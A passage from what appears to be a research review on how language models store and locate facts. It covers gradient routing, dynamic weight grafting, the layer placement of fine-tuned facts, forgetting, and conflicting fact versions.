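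The methods ranked in the same order on passages that models had memorized in ordinary pretraining, where the test switched off the neurons each method selected. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage reduced accuracy on that passage by 57.7% and on other memorized passages by 14.7%. Removing one mailing address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Either the method is imprecise, or the model uses some of the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate those texts.

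In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control where a model stores information as it is pretrained. The model makes predictions as usual, but for chosen tokens a mask blocks the error signal outside one region, so only that region learns from them. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed the error signal from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers.

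Deleting those neurons initially hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology. The group then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology but only 0.032 above it on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, so the region must have learned more about virology than those words.

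Cloud's group calls this *absorption*. They suggest that once a region has learned features that help with a topic, it also helps predict related text that wasn't routed there. This reduces the model's errors on that text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

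If absorption also happens without masks, the weights where an update stores a fact will depend partly on what earlier updates built, so training on the same sentence at two different steps could store the fact in different weights. None of these studies tested the loss decomposition on a routed model, which would be a good place to do so because the researchers would know both which text taught the model about a topic and which weights that text was allowed to update.

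## Where do facts learned in fine-tuning go?

Two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints differ by the effect of 2.1 billion tokens, and perhaps one sentence among them concerns the Space Needle. A fine-tuning run can consist almost entirely of sentences about the facts a researcher wants to study, and the researcher has the weights from just before it and just after it. Their difference,

$$\delta = \theta^{\text{ft}} - \theta^{\text{pre}}$$

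contains everything the model learned in the run. If the facts are invented, the old weights can't have held them.

The difference $\delta$ doesn't show where the facts are, though. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and some of the changes reflect the style of the training sentences or damage older knowledge. A new fact may also depend on old weights, such as those that carry a name to the end of the prompt. To find out which changes matter, researchers have added parts of $\delta$ to the old model and tested which facts it then gets right.

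### Swapping weights token by token

Ordinary weight grafting gives some of a model's weights their fine-tuned values and leaves the rest as they were, which produces one mixed model. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the choice change from one token of the prompt to the next. For weight matrix $c$ at token position $t$, the model uses

$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

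where the experimenter sets the mask $\gamma$. This works because a transformer can process a prompt one token at a time and store what later tokens need for attention. In "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the model can process the name with its new weights and the other words with its old ones, or the reverse.

The group fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 1.1 and Pythia) on 1,000 invented film records. Each record named two actors and appeared in about ten wordings. The main set put real actors in invented films. To test a model, the group gave it one actor and asked for the other. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's top five predictions.

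All four models did nearly as well as after full fine-tuning when they used the new weights at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt. With new weights everywhere except those two places, they did about as badly as before fine-tuning. In some cases one place was enough. If only the name gets the new weights, the model can add the co-star to the name's vector, and the old weights can carry that information to the last token and output the co-star. Nief's group calls this enrichment. If only the last token gets the new weights, the model can still produce the co-star by the recall route, in which the new weights work from a name vector that contains nothing from fine-tuning.

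The balance between the routes varied by model. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. When every token except the last had the new weights, including the name, only GPT-2 XL did well. In the other three models, enrichment therefore seems to have achieved little without the new weights at the last token, at least for this prompt.

Activation patching can't separate the two routes. Suppose we take the last token's vector from the fine-tuned model after layer 15 and put it into the old model, which then outputs the co-star. The vector would be the same whether the earlier layers looked up the co-star at that token or attention copied it from the name. A graft keeps the incoming vector and changes only the weights that process it. If old weights process the name and new weights at the last token then produce an invented co-star, the information must come from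 the new weights.

### Which matrices recall the new fact?

Grafting at a position swaps in every matrix in every layer, and the model uses the same matrices at every position. The result therefore shows where in the prompt the model uses the new information, but not which weights store it. To narrow down which weights do, Nief and colleagues grafted individual matrices at the last token.

The researchers first had to separate the facts from the skill of answering. Models trained on "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with Josh Hartnett" usually can't complete the sentence when it starts with Hartnett. The researchers trained one model on both orders, so that it knew the answers, and another only on the order opposite to the test, so that it knew the format. They then moved matrices from the first model into the second. Moving the feed-forward layers with only the attention output matrices worked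 nearly as well as moving them with all the attention matrices. In Gemma and Llama, the last quarter of the network accounted for most of the effect.

Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy, which surprised the researchers. They suggest these matrices learn to trigger the right lookup in the feed-forward layers. The matrices could also store part of the association themselves, as Nichani's proof allows. One weakness of the comparison is that the second model had seen the same pairs of actors in the other order. The graft shows which weights make a pair usable in the tested direction, but other weights may also hold information about the pair.

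The prominence of the upper layers fits the finding that extraction develops there first when models continue pretraining on new biographies. However, the group trained intensively, making ten passes over the data. When they used a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text, the two places together gave a similar pattern, but each route alone became weaker. The same happened when Gemma learned from twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model. Heavy training on a few facts may store them in more places than the model needs.

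### Early and late copies of a fact

Having a fact in several places can matter when a model has to reason from it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how OLMo-7B draws conclusions from newly learned facts. They call the components whose changed weights hold the fact *informative*. Upstream components turn the prompt into the right query for them, and downstream components turn what they return into an answer. The score for an informative component $C$ is the increase in a reward $R$, such as the log probability of the right answer, when only that component receives its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$:

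$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

The group estimated these scores with gradients instead of making every swap.

In one test, the model learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". In another, it learned "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Both answers combine the new fact with one the model had already learned, but the new fact is the first step in the language question and the second in the temple question. The informative scores were highest in early and middle feed-forward layers at the person's name for the language question, and in late feed-forward layers at the last token for the temple question. Some late attention heads also had informative scores in both tests.

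During training on a sentence, a model has no information about which questions will follow, so Feng and colleagues expected fine-tuning to store the fact in both regions. They tested this by freezing layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best.

| What the model had to complete | No layers frozen | First 24 frozen | Last 8 frozen | All frozen |
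|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact about where someone lives | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
| The language question | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.10 | 9.25 |
| The fact about who is mayor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| The temple question | 1.80 | 0.50 | 6.60 | 9.50 |

The model learned each fact perfectly with either region frozen. With the first 24 layers frozen, however, it could say that John Doe lived in Tokyo but mostly failed to work out the language. To get from Tokyo to Japanese, the model needs layers after the one that supplies "Tokyo", and a fact stored near the top leaves too few of them. The temple question instead needs the fact to be stored in later layers, because the model must get from the temple to Tokyo before it can look up the mayor.

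Hase's group found that edits succeed at almost any layer. Feng's results suggest that this holds only for direct questions, and that a fact's location affects what else the model can do with it. Feng's group recommends editing facts at every depth. Their results depended on the learning rate, though, and they focused on rates at which the model most reliably drew conclusions from the facts it had learned.

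Putting facts in the right layers isn't always enough for a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained first-step facts into layers 0 to 12 and second-step facts into layers 12 to 24, and also trained on two-step questions. The model still couldn't combine two new facts without writing out its reasoning. In Feng's tests, by contrast, one of the two facts came from pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* also added two-step questions to fine-tuning, and found that the model's accuracy on such questions about a held-out group of people stayed at chance, although it had memorized all the single-step facts about them.

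### Facts before their implications

Feng's group also suggested how a model learns to use stored facts in this way. In their account, when a model trains on a sentence that follows from a fact it already has, it can either memorize the sentence separately or learn to extract the fact and work out the rest. If it hasn't learned the fact yet, it can only memorize the sentence, so the order of the training data should matter.

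They tested this with a made-up rule. Each city had an animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, and "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of OLMo-7B on "dax" facts and their "wug" implications for 80 people, with the facts first, the implications first, or the two mixed together. Each copy then trained on "dax" facts about new people. The facts-first and mixed copies could often work out the "wug" statements for the new people. The implications-first copy did much worse, even though it had learned the same sentences about the original 80. The effect also appeared in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models. The implications-first copy still generalized slightly, and the researchers don't know why.

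Feng's group then used a different kind of weight grafting, which adds the changes from one stage of training to another model. Let $W_F$ be the weights after training on the facts, and $W_{F,\text{Impl}}$ the weights after further training on the implications. The group trained another copy on altered facts $F'$, which assigned the same people to different cities, and calculated

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\text{Impl}} - W_F)$$

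The grafted model should give the old animals if the second stage had taught only which animal goes with each person, and the animals of the new cities if it had taught the step from city to animal. The average rank of the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the group grafted the changes from a model trained only on the implications, and the rank was 8.38. The second stage had evidently taught the model a step it could apply to different facts, but it had also taught some of the original pairs, since the old animals' average rank improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

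Here, unusually, researchers know both when a group of weight changes occurred and what those changes do. But the changes span a whole training stage and the whole network, so the graft doesn't show what any one update added or where.

### A trace of training order

Fine-tuning in stages also lets researchers test whether a model's activations reflect when it learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that six groups of people lay along a line in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, ordered by how recently the model had trained on them. A classifier could tell the first group from the last, though much less accurately after mixed retraining.

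The 16,000 people were historical figures given random names, and the test used a form of question that was not in the training data. Names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones. Training on one group of names for fifteen passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end, so the position reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. To check whether the classifier was simply detecting longer vectors or more confident predictions, the researchers balanced the data for such differences, which removed little of the signal. After further training, the model's own answers identified which of two stages a name came from with 79.8% accuracy.

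These results don't show where the facts are stored. The classifier's input is a vector near the top of the network, which is the sum of what all the layers below have added, so a change in any of those layers could have shifted it. The lines from four separate runs with different names were also roughly parallel, which the researchers take as a sign that the direction already existed before fine-tuning. Because thousands of unrelated people share this direction, it can't contain the facts about each one.

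The trace also mainly reflects when the model trained on a name, rather than on a particular fact about it. In another experiment, two training stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them. The classifier could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. Someone could therefore use the trace to estimate how recently a model trained on the Space Needle, but would learn little about when it trained on the tower's location.

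### What happens to older facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can quickly damage its knowledge of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Including old biographies in the training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

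The researchers connect this collapse to overconfidence. As soon as the model had learned about individuals, it also began making confident guesses about people it had never seen, and fine-tuning had to correct these guesses first. Training on a subset of the original people caused no collapse, so the new associations seem to be responsible, rather than further training itself. An associative memory would behave this way if the keys for new names overlapped with those for old ones, and the group's small feed-forward network showed similar losses.

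O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much of an older fact a model retains when it can no longer answer questions about it. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another as repeated statements. In 54 cases, the model ended up failing every question about a fact, but the statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned it. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact learned later.

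This suggests that the model was retrieving newer facts when asked about older ones. But the researchers didn't show that the old answers were recoverable, and the model may have become more likely to produce any sentence of this kind. They also tried to keep the facts apart by training small sets of added weights that respond to different input directions. This reduced the overlap between the sets from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 1 means identical, but didn't clearly improve retention. Because the overlap was already so small, the result is weak evidence about interference in general.

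### Two versions of one fact

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied what happens when a model learns two contradictory answers. They trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies, which differed only in the university or the employer. For comparison, they also trained a clean copy of each model on one biography per person.

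Researchers used each layer's vector to calculate what the model would predict at that point. In GPT-2 XL, the conflicted and clean models became more certain at the same rate until layer 40 of 48. After that, the clean model continued to become more certain, while the conflicted model became less certain which answer to predict. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

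The group then replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with those from the clean model. Replacing 30 well-chosen heads produced the clean model's answer in 68% to 98% of the cases with invented people, depending on the model. For facts about real people and events, to which the researchers had added false alternatives, the range was 35% to 61%. They also looked for heads that resolve such conflicts in general, but replacing the heads that were important in at least half of the cases was much less effective. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two versions and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

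That is possible, but the experiment shows where the conflict affects the prediction, and doesn't identify the weights that store each version. A single memory could return a mixture of both universities that might become visible only when the model has to choose between them. The group left feed-forward layers largely unexamined. The model also trained on both versions together, so the result doesn't show what happens when one replaces the other. In Davidson's experiments, the models that accepted both the old and new answers had learned them in sequence, but that study didn't examine the weights.

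Nief's group grafted weights from models that had learned false casts for real films. The two routes looked much the same as they had for invented films. The test measured only whether the model gave the new co-star, so the old one could still have been in the weights.

### Building on what the model already has

Some new facts follow a pattern that the model can work out from its existing knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) created such facts by giving every answer in a known relation an arbitrary label. For example, if the label for Europe is "crab", then Paris goes with "crab". They trained the model on some of the places without telling it the rule, then tested whether it would also match Munich with "crab".

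Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's vector for the place. Across 70 relations, this accuracy predicted how well the new labels generalized, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original relation, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

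The models learned all the labels they trained on, whether or not those labels generalized. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning attaches new information to existing structure. If the vectors for Paris and Munich share a readable "Europe" direction, linking that direction to "crab" covers both cities. If they don't, the model has to link "crab" to each training city separately, and those links don't extend to Munich, which it didn't train on. The errors fit this account. For example, when a model gave Munich the label for Asia, the classifier was more likely to have ranked Asia highly than the model's original answers were. But the study compared accuracies and did not examine which weights had changed.

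Existing knowledge also affects how fast a model learns. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B the code numbers of 800 medical terms. The model learned a code after 2.9 passes on average if it had produced that code at least once in 50 random attempts before fine-tuning, and after 11.4 passes if it had not. Fine-tuning may therefore sometimes strengthen a fact that the model stored weakly in pretraining, rather than teach it a new one.

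### What carries over to pretraining?

Fine-tuning starts with a model that can already carry information from a name to an answer, so it provides little evidence about facts learned around the early plateau, before that routing has formed. It also concentrates training on a few facts. In pretraining, a sentence about the Space Needle shares its update with about two million other tokens, and the next one may not come for months. The copies of a fact that Nief's group found at high learning rates might not form in pretraining.

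Old and new facts do seem to coexist in pretrained models. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where a model could produce an up-to-date fact, such as the current head of a company, but gave the outdated one by default. Adding a date to the question produced the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. In O'Neill's experiment the answer tended to be the newest fact, whereas here it tended to be the older one, perhaps because more of the training text supported the older fact.

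Feng's explanation concerns pretraining directly, though the group tested it in a later stage of training. Ordinary pretraining data is shuffled, which resembles the condition where facts and implications were mixed. A common fact will usually appear in the data before many of its implications. For a rare fact, the order could depend on chance, and two training runs on the same documents might differ in what the model can infer from it.

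Dynamic weight grafting could also be used to compare two pretraining checkpoints, but their weights would also differ because of everything else in the data, and the earlier checkpoint might already hold part of the fact. Huang, Yang and Potts avoided both problems by continuing to train two copies of one Pythia checkpoint, one with inserted passages and one without, but they copied activations between the models rather than weights. Grafting weights between two such models, with Chang's invented facts as the inserted text, would test whether facts learned in pretraining use the same two routes.
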